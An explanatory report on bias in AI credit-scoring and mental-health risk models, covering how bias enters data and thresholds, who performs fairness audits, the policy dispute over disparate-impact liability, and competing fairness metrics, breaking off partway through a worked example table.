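# Bias in AI Credit Scoring and Mental-Health Applications, and the Case for Fairness Audits

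## How credit scores and mental-health AI can treat groups unequally

A credit score estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan. Lenders once left that judgement to a loan officer who met the applicant, but many now leave most or all of it to a statistical model. Some health services are developing similar models to estimate which patients will fall ill or attempt suicide, and people in distress can turn to a chatbot for advice. Any of these systems can serve some groups, such as women, older people or an ethnic minority, worse than others.

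In *A Literature Review on Bias in Supervised Machine Learning*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons, Charles and colleagues (2024) at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority define bias as unjustified differences in predictions or decisions between groups. A difference in lending decisions may be justified, because two groups may differ in income or debts, which a lender may have good reason to consider. A fairness audit is a structured test of whether a system's decisions or errors differ between groups, with a record of the findings and any action taken.

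### From loan application to price

A lender builds a credit model from its past loans. For each loan, it knows what the applicant reported, what the credit file contained at the time, and whether the borrower later repaid. These loans are the training data, and the outcome of each one, repaid or defaulted, is the label. A computer program finds the combination of variables that best predicts the label in the past loans. The lender then applies that formula to new applicants to estimate each one's probability of default, such as 6%.

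A probability is not yet a decision. For that the lender needs a threshold, the level of risk at which yes becomes no. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives a deliberately simple case: a bank earns the interest if the borrower repays and loses the whole loan otherwise. If p is the probability of repayment, z the interest rate and s the size of the loan, the expected profit is

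p · z · s − (1 − p) · s.

A bank that lends $10,000 at 10% interest expects to earn $450 from an applicant with a 95% chance of repaying and to lose $100 on one with a 90% chance. It breaks even when the chance of repaying is 1/(1 + z), where z is the interest rate, which is about 91% here. At this rate, a bank that cares only about profit refuses anyone whose default risk is above roughly 9%.

Lenders often do more than approve or refuse a loan. The system in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Credit Risk Assessment using Machine Learning* (2025) sorts applicants into low, moderate and high risk, which lead to approval, a review or a refusal, and it can calculate the interest rate from the same bands. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied an American online platform that fully automated approval and pricing. The platform estimated what share of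 each loan it would fail to recover and priced the loan to earn a target return, which rose with that share. Overestimating risk can therefore harm approved borrowers, who pay too much, as well as rejected applicants. A test that looks only at approvals would miss the overcharging. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) similarly criticizes common fairness measures for first turning scores into yes-or-no decisions, which means they assess the model together with one particular decision rule.

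### Three kinds of mental-health AI

*Artificial intelligence in mental health care* (Abu-Mahfouz, AlFehaid and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 earlier reviews and found tools for every stage of care, from screening to treatment. Most were prototypes, and few had been tested on patients outside the data used to build them. Accuracy usually dropped in those tests.

The mental-health tools closest to credit scoring predict risk from health records. Developers fit a model to data on past patients whose outcomes they know, such as laboratory values, age, earlier diagnoses and use of services, as *Navigating promise and perils* describes for mental health care around childbirth. One Dutch institution, GGzE, built a model from the records of 5,044 patients to predict suicide incidents within a month among people in hospital with severe mental illness. Hummel, Lorenz-Artz and colleagues (2026), in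 *Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data*, followed the team that built it. GGzE had not yet put the model into clinical use, but the researchers describe the problems with its data unusually frankly.

Other tools try to detect illness from how someone speaks or writes, or from what a phone or watch records. *AI-driven complex systems redefine cognitive science* lists signals such as sleep, heart-rate variability, step counts, how widely a person moves around, the rhythm of calls and texts, and pauses in speech.

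Some mental-health chatbots, such as Wysa, lead users through exercises drawn from cognitive behavioural therapy. Patients and clinicians can also discuss almost anything with general-purpose language models, which are AI systems trained on text that answer in text. Abu-Mahfouz and colleagues report small to moderate short-term improvements in depressive symptoms from conversational programs, mostly in short, small trials. A chatbot usually produces no risk score that a tester could compare between groups. Unequal treatment would instead appear in the advice it gives or the urgency it conveys.

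### The two errors and who pays for them

Most of the other systems look for a particular outcome, such as a default or a suicide attempt. A false positive is a person whom the model flags but who would not have had that outcome. A false negative is a person whom the model passes over and who does have it. (Authors who predict repayment instead of default swap the two names.)

In lending, a false positive harms the applicant, because the lender refuses someone who would have repaid. A false negative costs the lender money, though it also harms a borrower left with a debt they can't pay. In mental health, the false negative is usually the more serious error for the person being assessed, because nobody follows up with someone at risk.

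False positives in mental-health applications can also harm patients, because a high-risk label can lead to admission to a psychiatric ward or close observation. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which participants chose whether to send medical help or the police to men in a mental-health crisis, whose race and religion were randomly varied. Sending medical staff to a violent patient may put the staff in danger, while sending police to a nonviolent patient may endanger the patient.

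When an outcome is rare, the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases is severe. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies. Depending on the outcome and the study design, the models identified between 45% and 82% of the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide, and correctly ruled out 91% to 95% of the others. Of 10,000 people who leave hospital after treatment for self-harm, about 2%, or 200, die by suicide within a year. A model that identifies half of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 590 people, 490 of them wrongly, and miss 100 who die. Spittal and colleagues conclude that such models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment.

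A lower threshold would catch more of the 200 but raise more false alarms, and no threshold eliminates both missed cases and false alarms. Fairness depends on how each type of error is spread across groups, and the formal fairness criteria differ largely in which comparison between groups they require.

### Where bias enters

Bias can enter an AI system both before the model is built and after it is finished. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), written for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes three kinds: systemic bias, which institutions produce through their ordinary rules; statistical bias in data and models; and human bias in judgement. In practice these mix, so it is easier to follow a system from its data to its use.

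A lender can learn whether someone repays only by lending to them. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, 2019) explains that lenders therefore build their models on previously granted loans, then use them on everyone who applies. If a bank has long refused most young people with short credit histories, it has few repayment records for them, and those few come from applicants who were exceptional in some way.

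The severity of this distortion in the model depends on why the bank refused people. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) distinguishes refusals based only on recorded attributes from refusals that also reflect unrecorded factors relevant to repayment. For instance, staff may turn down an applicant with a county court judgment (a British court order to pay a debt) even though the scorecard would accept them. If the model has no variable for such judgments, accepted and refused applicants who look identical in the data differ in ways that affect repayment. Lenders try to correct for this with "reject inference", which assigns a presumed outcome to refused applicants, but they can check those presumptions only by lending to some of them. The missing outcomes also undermine testing, because an auditor can compare predictions with repayments only for people the lender accepted. Bogiatzis-Gibbons and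 colleagues note that groups refused credit may remain missing from the data.

Clinicians at GGzE considered the institution's suicide-prevention questionnaire the most promising source of predictors. The protocol required it every year for every patient, but the developers found a recent one in only 21.95% of cases. Clinicians suspected that colleagues often filled it in only when they were already worried about a patient. It was missing more often for patients under 18 than for older patients, although suicide incidents were about as common in both groups. Because so many questionnaires were missing, the developers had to build the predictors from other records. They also dropped ethnicity as a predictor because so many entries were blank. The missing entries would also make it harder to compare the model's errors between ethnic groups later.

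The repayment label used to train a credit model records whether borrowers repaid on the terms the lender set. Borrowers who were charged more had larger instalments to meet, so a default may partly reflect an old pricing decision. The problem is worse if the developer uses past approvals as the label, because the model then learns to imitate the loan officers, including their prejudices.

Mental-health data have no outcome as clear-cut as a missed payment. A diagnosis records a clinician's conclusion about a patient they saw, so someone who was ill but never got an appointment enters the data as healthy. Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour (2026), in *Bias in AI systems*, identify limited access to services as one reason why data on disadvantaged groups are poor. Health spending, which some developers have used as a label for medical need, has a similar flaw. Even suicide incidents were hard to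 count at GGzE. Two registers gave different totals, partly because the medical director's office kept only severe cases, and clinical experts thought the overall numbers were too low. It was also sometimes unclear whether a patient had meant to die.

A faulty label is harder to detect than missing data. If clinicians underdiagnose depression in one group, a model that misses the same people will match the clinical records and appear accurate in any audit that relies on them.

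Even if a lender deletes race from its data, other variables can act as proxies, or stand-ins, for it. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, for example, postcodes carry much of the same information. Deleting postcodes too may not help much. Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues warn that bias can move to the remaining variables, and that removing every suspect variable may make the model much less accurate.

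Mental-health data often contain a proxy for something no one measured. GGzE's developers estimated each patient's social support from the number of contacts in the file and the kind of relationship, knowing that this was a rough substitute. A patient who shares no language with the person filling in the form may have a large family but no contacts listed. Phone data have the same weakness, since a low step count can reflect either depression or wheelchair use.

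A lender's choice of risk threshold can create a gap in approvals between groups, even when the model estimates every applicant's risk perfectly. Suppose most applicants in one group have a default risk near 8% and most in another have a risk near 12%. If the lender sets the threshold at 10%, it accepts most of the first group and refuses most of the second. If it raises the threshold to 15% and keeps the same model, it accepts nearly everyone.

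Spittal and colleagues found that suicide models commonly flag patients whose scores are in the top 5%. If incomplete records lower one group's scores even slightly, the number of its members who are flagged can fall sharply, and they get less attention than people in other groups at equal risk.

**How staff use the output.** A loan officer who can override the model may do so more readily for some customers than for others. Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues cite a study of American bail decisions in which human overrides widened the gap between Black and white defendants, so human review does not guarantee fairness. Hummel and colleagues warn that a clinician whose first impression matches the model may ignore contrary evidence, and that one who disagrees with the model may defer to it out of caution. If the model underestimates risk in one group, clinicians who defer to it may miss at-risk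 patients in that group.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Two concepts from US discrimination law recur throughout the debate. Disparate treatment means treating someone less favourably than a similar person because of a protected trait, such as race or sex. A lender would do this if it added two points to every woman's estimated risk. Disparate impact means that a rule disadvantages a protected group more than others without mentioning the trait, and without sufficient justification. Refusing everyone with under three years of credit history in the country might qualify, since it would exclude many recent immigrants, but much would depend on whether the rule helped to predict repayment. According to Coots and colleagues, creditworthiness is the only business reason that US courts have accepted for such a disparity in lending.

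Leaving race and sex out of a model prevents the most obvious form of disparate treatment, but it does little about disparate impact, because proxies for race and sex remain in the data. Adjusting scores by race to close a gap can itself be disparate treatment, since the lender is treating applicants differently because of their race.

These group comparisons work poorly for disability, which can include mental illness. Schwartz and colleagues point out that a system may screen out one person because of a particular disability even when disabled people as a group fare as well as everyone else.

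### Who carries out an audit

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit as a comparison of how a system performs with how it is supposed to perform, within a wider process of holding someone to account. An operator can test its system thoroughly and then ignore the result. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) calls audits that give false assurance about a poor system "audit washing".

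The simplest arrangement is an internal audit, in which the operator's own staff test the system. They can usually examine everything and are well placed to get faults fixed, but the public rarely hears what they find. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) recounts one exception that became public in 2018, when Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women.

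An operator can also hire an outside firm to do the audit. This gives the auditor some independence, though the client pays and often controls publication. The hiring-software company HireVue commissioned such an audit and shared the final report only under a non-disclosure agreement, and critics accused it of misrepresenting the results.

Finally, journalists, academics or campaigners can test a system without the operator's help. In the best-known case, the news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that a score for predicting reoffending wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. Outsiders are free to publish, but they have the least access to the system, as Sasha Costanza-Chock, one of the researchers behind *Who Audits the Auditors?*, told Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?*. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), an outside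 audit of Uber's pay and pricing, adds that such work often depends on behaviour that anyone can observe. Lending can be harder to audit this way because loan refusals are not usually public.

Some writers call a hired consultant a "third party", while others reserve the term for people with no contract. Raji and colleagues note that work by journalists and academics does not conventionally count as an audit, but it does in this report. Some arrangements fall in between. For example, the platform that Coots and colleagues studied gave them its loan records and every variable in its model but withheld the risk score, so they had to build a substitute.

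People disagree about how much access auditors need, and companies cite trade secrets and privacy as reasons to limit it. To test this, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small models on artificial data and had a simulated auditor estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions. More test queries and computing power improved the estimate more than access to the model's inner workings did. The models had only five inputs and were far simpler than a lender's, but the result is encouraging for outsiders who can submit test cases and only want to measure a gap in predictions. To check whether the predictions were right, they would also need data on who repaid or who fell ill, which they can't get by querying the model.

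## Three positions on fairness audits

Outside auditors usually have to ask the operator for loan records or patient outcomes, and the operator can refuse. Consumer groups want the law to require audits and to keep the auditors independent. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that writes the rules on credit discrimination, decided in 2026 that the main law it applies forbids only intentional discrimination, so a gap between groups does not by itself violate it. Some academics distrust audits because they fear that an audit can make a harmful system look acceptable when it would be better not to use it.

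### The case for compulsory, independent audits

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, first passed in 1974, already requires American lenders to give refused applicants the specific main reasons for the decision. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), a non-profit that represents low-income consumers, wants similar rights for people refused a rented home or a bank account, along with notice that a company used AI and a right to dispute the result.

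An explanation lets people correct an error in their files, but it rarely reveals discrimination. Suppose a lender tells a woman that her credit history is too short. She can check whether that is true, but not how many men with equally short histories got a loan, or whether a different model would have predicted repayment as well while refusing fewer women. Only someone with the records of many applicants can make those comparisons, which is why consumer groups ask for audits as well as explanations.

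Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter oversight of finance, describes such a case in its *Response to the House Financial Services Committee Democrats' Request for Information* (2026). Earnest Operations, a student-loan company, settled with the Massachusetts attorney general for $2.5 million in 2025 over a model that used default rates at each applicant's college. The variable penalised graduates of historically Black colleges, even some with strong credit scores. A graduate would have had little chance of noticing this from a refusal letter. The Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can also act as proxies, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

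Supporters of compulsory audits also doubt that companies will look for bias unless someone makes them. Consumer Reports' *AI in Consumer Finance Landscape Analysis* (2026) points out that consumer demand is not the main driver of AI development, which leaves consumers with little influence. People who want a loan can compare interest rates but not lenders' error rates, so a lender wins few customers by being fairer. Looking for bias also carries a legal risk, because a lender that measures a gap between groups and doesn't address it has created evidence for anyone who later sues.

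A company that checks its own model for bias can choose what to compare it with. The *2025 Access to Credit Report* from Upstart, an American AI lending platform, simulates approvals and prices for all the company's 2025 applicants and compares its model's results with those of a traditional one. Such a comparison can show an improvement on older methods even if one group still fares worse than another under both. The law firm Relman Colfax, which monitored Upstart's lending independently, compared groups under Upstart's model. According to Better Markets, the firm found gaps in approval rates for Black applicants that were statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice. Upstart declined to adopt an available model that would have discriminated less.

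A flawed model can also harm more people than a prejudiced loan officer can, because it repeats the same mistake with every applicant and several lenders may buy it. The National Consumer Law Center reports that Wells Fargo wrongly froze or closed customers' accounts between 2011 and 2016, relying largely on an automated fraud detector. In 2022 the CFPB ordered the bank to pay $160 million to more than a million people. The case shows how many people one automated system can harm before anyone stops it, although it concerned errors in general rather than bias.

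Better Markets wants lenders to test a model for disparate impact before using it and to examine every input as a possible proxy. Lenders would also have to search for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups, and adopt one if it is materially less discriminatory. The duty to adopt is aimed at cases like Upstart's, where an independent monitor found a problem but the company could decline the remedy. Once a model is in use, independent auditors would check it, and the lender would keep the inputs, model versions and records needed to reconstruct any decision. Lenders, rather than applicants, would bear the burden of proof on whether a system is fair.

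In November 2026 the group repeated the central demands in a report that called for independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that a fact sheet released a week later criticised new guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, for leaving banks to decide how AI affects fair lending. Evan LeFlore, who runs the group's AI work, asked how a bank that can't explain a refusal can call its processes credible.

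The advocates disagree about whether a lender should get legal protection in return for a good audit. A "safe harbour" is a promise that a company won't be liable if it follows certain steps. Better Markets would consider a narrow one for lenders that can document, for instance, an honest search for less discriminatory models. The National Consumer Law Center rejects even a narrow one. If the steps prevent harm, it argues, companies that follow them will break the law less often and so face fewer claims anyway. If the steps don't prevent harm, immunity would leave injured consumers to bear the loss. This argument is persuasive where compliance is easy to judge, but a lender may hesitate to search for bias if an honest search can be used against it.

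In mental health, the argument for compulsory testing is more about safety. The Consumer Federation of America (2024) compared AI with medicines, where policymakers act to prevent risks before a product reaches the market, and argued that algorithms affecting important aspects of life must also be reviewed and tested. It was writing about finance, but the comparison fits a suicide-risk model at least as well. Borrowers know when a lender has refused them, but a patient whom a model wrongly rates as low-risk may never learn that there was a score, because the only consequence is that nobody follows up. Complaints will therefore seldom expose a model that misses more at-risk patients in one group than in another.

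Professional bodies have begun to ask for such protection. The American Psychological Association's 2025 health advisory on chatbots and wellness apps listed algorithmic bias among the risks to users and called for stronger regulation and better evidence. Calling for these is not the same as calling for independent fairness audits. Chatbots are also harder to audit than risk scores because they usually give advice instead of a number.

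### What each party stands to gain or lose

Borrowers whom lenders have often turned down have the most to gain. When the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development organisations sued the CFPB over its new rule in October 2026, they said the stakes were homes and businesses people could not otherwise afford. Their lawyers come from the National Consumer Law Center and the Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights law organisation. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, quotes the Center's Odette Williamson, who says that credit discrimination persists, "sometimes in new and disguised ways", in the age of AI-enhanced products. The two organisations would also lose a legal tool they use on their clients' behalf.

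Audits could also hurt borrowers if testing delays a better model. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) lists the possible benefits of machine learning in credit: fewer mistaken refusals, fewer loans to people who can't repay, and service to customers lenders have overlooked. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top regulator, has also said AI can expand access to credit. Campbell reported in *Fed's Bowman* (2026) that she thinks banks should decide for themselves how best to use new technology. How much an audit hurts borrowers depends on how long it takes and whether the new model is more accurate for them.

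Lenders save money if they no longer have to worry about unintended gaps between groups. The law firm Winthrop & Weinstine expects the CFPB's rule to reduce banks' compliance and litigation risk (*CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*). The saving is smaller for a lender that operates in several states, because state authorities can still bring such cases. LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) therefore advises lenders to treat much of the risk as having moved to the states. But lenders may also be turning away good customers. Rouzer cites an estimate that American financial institutions would take in $2 billion more a year if Black customers had the same access to financial products as white ones. That figure is revenue, so it does not subtract the cost of the extra business.

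An audit costs a small lender more, relative to its size, than it costs a large one. Better Markets concedes this and asks Congress not to burden community banks disproportionately, many of which serve the borrowers audits should protect. But it would keep consumer protections the same at every lender, and it suggests that smaller lenders share AI infrastructure.

Firms that sell fairness testing would gain customers from a legal duty to audit, and would probably lose some if only intentional discrimination were illegal. Some organisations have more than one role. Relman Colfax monitored Upstart and also represents plaintiffs in another lawsuit that seeks to overturn the CFPB's rule, according to National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. Consumer Reports has written its own standard for AI in consumer finance, and its *The Consumer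 Finance AI Standard* argues that looser federal rules strengthen the case for an independent standard. These interests are a reason to ask who paid for a test and what the tester could earn from the next one, though they don't make the findings wrong. The same questions apply equally to an auditor hired by a lender.

Fairness audits would give hospitals and clinicians evidence about which patients a model fails before they rely on it. They would first have to collect better data, including data on ethnicity, which GGzE's developers found too incomplete to use as a predictor. Patients would have to trust the institution with that information. Developers would face delay and expense, but a credible test might help them sell a good product. Psychologists have a professional duty to warn about unsafe chatbots, and also a commercial interest in doing so, since some chatbots compete with them.

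### The case for punishing only intentional discrimination

The CFPB bases its main argument on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex and certain other traits. In the text of its new rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the agency notes that the Supreme Court has never held that every anti-discrimination law covers disparate impact. The Court examines each law separately for language about effects. It has found such language in employment law, which forbids certain practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, and in housing law, which forbids acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The credit statute has no equivalent phrase. The agency concludes that Congress outlawed unequal treatment in lending but not neutral rules with unequal results.

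The statute's legislative history, however, supports disparate-impact liability, as the CFPB itself acknowledges. A Senate committee wrote in 1976 that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". It named *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact, as a guide to applying the Act. A House report also supports that reading. The Federal Reserve relied entirely on this history when it wrote the effects test into its regulation in 1977. Much of the legal dispute is therefore about whether a committee's explanation can add a test that the enacted text does not mention.

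The National Consumer Law Center replies that the Act's text does mention disparate impact, because it forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits, and the Court used those words in *Griggs*. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the phrase in *Griggs* comes from the Court's reasoning, while the employment statute itself says "because of". The Center also cites the Supreme Court's 2015 housing decision, under which a law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions and not only to the actor's mindset. But the CFPB objects that the credit statute contains no such reference.

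The critics' stronger argument is that regulators in administrations of both parties read the Act as covering disparate impact for almost 50 years. The Department of Justice and several other federal bodies jointly stated that reading in 1994. Congress amended the Act several times without changing that reading, and the Court gave weight to similar acquiescence in its housing decision. The National Consumer Law Center says it "strains credulity" that everyone misread the statute for so long. The CFPB answers that matching the regulation to the statute matters more than anyone's reliance on the old reading. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, though public opposition can't settle what a statute means. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and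 Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether the courts will agree with the agency.

The second argument is about what lenders do when they fear a lawsuit over numbers. A lender can refuse most of one group even if it has estimated every risk correctly, as in the earlier example with a 10% threshold. To avoid a lawsuit, it could make riskier loans to everyone, drop a variable that helps predict repayment, or quietly relax the threshold for one group, which would be disparate treatment. Greenberg Traurig quotes the Bureau's concern that creditors would feel compelled to balance their lending by race. The new rule also cites a 2025 executive order that makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. Both rest on the moral view that the law should protect each applicant from unequal treatment, and that it defeats this purpose if it gives lenders a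 reason to count applicants by race.

Critics reply that the effects test never required equal numbers. Under the old official commentary, which the National Consumer Law Center reproduces, a lender could keep a practice with unequal effects if it met a legitimate business need that a less unequal practice could not reasonably meet as well. The lender in the example could defend its threshold on those terms. Supporters of the new rule can answer that a defence in court comes late and costs money, so a cautious lender may adjust its numbers well before a case reaches a judge. Finding out whether lenders do this would take evidence of their behaviour as well as legal argument.

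AI makes the intent standard harder to apply. The CFPB's rule still forbids a neutral-looking variable if someone chose it as a proxy to favour or disadvantage a group. But a program that searches thousands of variables for predictors of default may end up using a proxy that nobody intended. Better Markets argues that analysis of effects is often the only way to detect this kind of discrimination. A defender of the CFPB's view could reply that if nobody intended harm and the variable does predict repayment, there is no discrimination to detect. The two sides can agree on all the facts about such a model and still disagree about whether it wrongs anyone. Audits would still have some value under an intent standard, since a large unexplained gap can be the first sign that someone has tampered with a model or its inputs.

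The third argument is cost. Congress instructed the CFPB to find and address rules that are outdated or unduly burdensome, and the agency presents its amendments as making compliance easier. FindKnowDo's *OCC Drops "Disparate Impact" Oversight*, a commentary on a similar retreat by the Comptroller of the Currency, recounts small banks' longstanding complaint that examiners compared them with "peer" banks that had a much larger or longer presence in the same area. If they are right, some findings of disparate impact reflected a poor choice of comparison, which is a good reason to improve the test but a weaker one to abolish it. The National Consumer Law Center reports that plaintiffs in one of the lawsuits against the rule say the CFPB's cost-benefit analysis falls short of what federal law requires.

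### The case that audits can legitimise harmful systems

An audit compares a system with some standard, and a terrible system can pass if the standard is narrow. Os Keyes, Jevan Hutson and Meredith Durbin made this point in their 2019 satire *A Mulching Proposal*. They imagine an algorithm that selects elderly people to be ground into food. The designers then correct its bias between groups, make its decisions transparent and provide a means of appeal. The improved system still kills people, even though it meets common standards of fairness, accountability and transparency.

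Real cases are less extreme, but the same logic applies. A lender could offer ruinous loans to every group equally often and at the same price, and a test that only compares groups would find nothing wrong. In mental health, most alarms from the suicide model in the earlier example are false, and the model misses half of the deaths. Developers might spread those errors evenly between men and women or between ethnic groups. That would make the model fairer in one sense, but it would still be too inaccurate for screening, whatever an audit of group differences found.

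Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum developed a broader version of the argument in *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They wrote that treating bias as a technical fault draws attention away from its social causes and from the question of whether anyone should build the system at all. A successful fix can even do harm if, for example, improving facial recognition for Black faces also makes the surveillance of Black people more effective. In *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability* (2019), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale similarly distinguished earlier critics, who mainly tried to improve existing systems, from a newer group that asks whether organisations should use them and who should govern them.

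Audits can displace stronger remedies. A hospital manager who sees a certificate may stop asking whether the money would be better spent on nurses. A regulator short of staff may accept an audit in place of an inspection. A company can publicise the finding that suits it, as critics accused HireVue of doing. The American Psychological Association gave a related warning in its advisory, that enthusiasm for AI should not distract from repairing the mental-health system.

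One reply is that an audit can persuade an organisation to abandon a system, as happened with Amazon's hiring algorithm. An audit can also examine more than gaps between groups. The National Consumer Law Center wants companies to check routinely that a model is statistically sound and accurately predicts what it is meant to predict, and an inaccurate suicide model would fail that test. But the test would not catch the lender with ruinous loans, because a model can predict defaults very well and still serve a business that depends on customers who struggle to repay.

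Refusing to use a system has drawbacks too, because somebody still has to make the decision. A loan officer's decisions may be more biased than the model's, and a clinician without a risk score may overlook the same patients the model would miss. The case for abandoning a system is strongest when the alternative is known to be better or when the organisation need not make the decision at all. A lender need not offer predatory loans, for example, but a hospital has to decide which patients to follow up.

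Safe harbours matter so much under this argument because they protect companies that pass an audit from lawsuits, so the audit replaces another remedy. This gives the National Consumer Law Center, which wants routine testing, and the academics who distrust such testing the same reason to oppose that protection.

### Where the positions part

When a lender's model refuses Black applicants more often than white ones, the first question is whether another model would predict repayment about as well with a smaller gap. If lenders can usually find one, they can reduce disparities without setting quotas, and the CFPB has much less reason to fear racial balancing. If they rarely can, narrowing the gap will make predictions less accurate, and someone will have to bear the losses. Two other questions are whether the threat of liability leads lenders to build better models or just to adjust the numbers,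 and whether audits usually lead them to fix problems or only to obtain a certificate. The case for abandoning a model also depends on how it compares with the people who would decide instead.

Better evidence could narrow those disagreements, but others would remain. Suppose everyone agreed that the lender did not intend to discriminate, that every variable helped to predict repayment, and that the model still refused one group far more often. The CFPB holds that this breaks no federal credit law, while its critics see a harm that the lender should have to justify and, where a reasonable alternative exists, remove. They also disagree about who should have to prove the case, and how much lost accuracy or added expense a smaller gap in refusals would justify. Those who doubt the value of audits would also ask whether the loan was worth having.

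## Which measure of fairness an audit should use

An auditor looking for a gap between groups has to decide what to compare. ProPublica objected that the reoffending score, COMPAS, labeled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the high-risk label was right about equally often for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both were correct. Recorded reoffending was more common among Black defendants (51%) than among white defendants (39%), and when those rates differ, a score whose high-risk label is right equally often for both groups will have different error rates for each.

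Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, count more than twenty definitions of fairness in machine-learning research and find no consensus on which to prefer. Much of the dispute over fairness in credit and health care concerns only a few of them.

### The main criteria

In the formulas below, "outcome" is the event the model predicts, and the vertical bar means "among", so P(flagged | A) is the share of group A that the model flags.

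Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires the model to flag the same share of every group:

P(flagged | A) = P(flagged | B).

In lending, the adverse impact ratio shows how far decisions depart from it:

adverse impact ratio = approval rate of the protected group ÷ approval rate of the comparison group.

If a lender approves 60% of women and 80% of men, the ratio of the two approval rates is 0.75. American hiring guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. Hurlin and colleagues consider such cut-offs ad hoc and prefer statistical tests, which account for chance differences in small samples.

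Demographic parity requires equal approval rates across groups, so it protects groups that lenders shut out, whatever the reason. But it ignores who repays, so a lender that follows it may give different answers to two equally creditworthy people from different groups. The lender may also approve people who then default, and Hurlin and colleagues think a default is likely to harm a borrower far more than a refusal. One refinement compares only applicants with similar incomes, jobs and credit histories, but this can hurt the people it should protect. For example, women have fewer severe car accidents than men with the same driving record, so an insurer that charges both the same overcharges the women.

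Equal opportunity requires that people who merit the favourable decision receive it at the same rate in every group. For a loan, those are the people who would repay:

P(approved | would repay, A) = P(approved | would repay, B).

For a screening programme that offers help, they are the people who will fall ill:

P(flagged | will fall ill, A) = P(flagged | will fall ill, B).

Equal opportunity means equal false positive rates in lending and equal false negative rates in screening. It doesn't require equal error rates among applicants who would default or people without the condition being screened for. A lender could meet it and still make far more unaffordable loans in one group than in another.

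Equalised odds closes that loophole by requiring both kinds of error to be equally common:

P(flagged | outcome, A) = P(flagged | outcome, B), and
P(flagged | no outcome, A) = P(flagged | no outcome, B).

A developer may be able to meet this requirement only by making predictions worse for the group the model already predicts well.

Predictive parity looks at the flagged people and asks how many of them have the outcome. That share is the positive predictive value, or PPV:

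P(outcome | flagged, A) = P(outcome | flagged, B).

Predictive parity protects people from a label that is less reliable for their group. It does not help people the model should have flagged but didn't, and it allows a lender to refuse applicants who would have repaid more often in one group than in another.

Calibration within groups applies to the score itself. Among people with a score of s, a share s should have the outcome, whichever group they belong to:

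P(outcome | score = s, A) = P(outcome | score = s, B) = s.

Calibration matters most where the score sets a price, because a lender that overestimates a group's risk overcharges its members. But a calibrated model can still discriminate. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives the example of a bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood. If Black and white residents of each neighbourhood default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated. Yet if Black applicants mostly live in high-risk neighbourhoods, the bank can refuse nearly all of them, including good risks it could have identified from their incomes and credit histories.

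### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova explains the COMPAS dispute with one formula. In it, p is the base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome. TPR is the true positive rate, the share of those people whom the model flags, and FPR is the false positive rate.

In a group of N people, p × N have the outcome, and the model flags TPR × p × N of them. These correct flags are a share PPV of all flags, so the total number of flags is TPR × p × N ÷ PPV. The rest of the flags, a share 1 − PPV, are false alarms. Dividing the false alarms by the (1 − p) × N people without the outcome gives

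FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, everything on the right is equal except p/(1 − p). Their false positive rates must therefore differ. Suppose a model has a PPV of 40% and a TPR of 60% in both groups, each of 1,000 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) |
| Of these, flagged | 60 | 120 |
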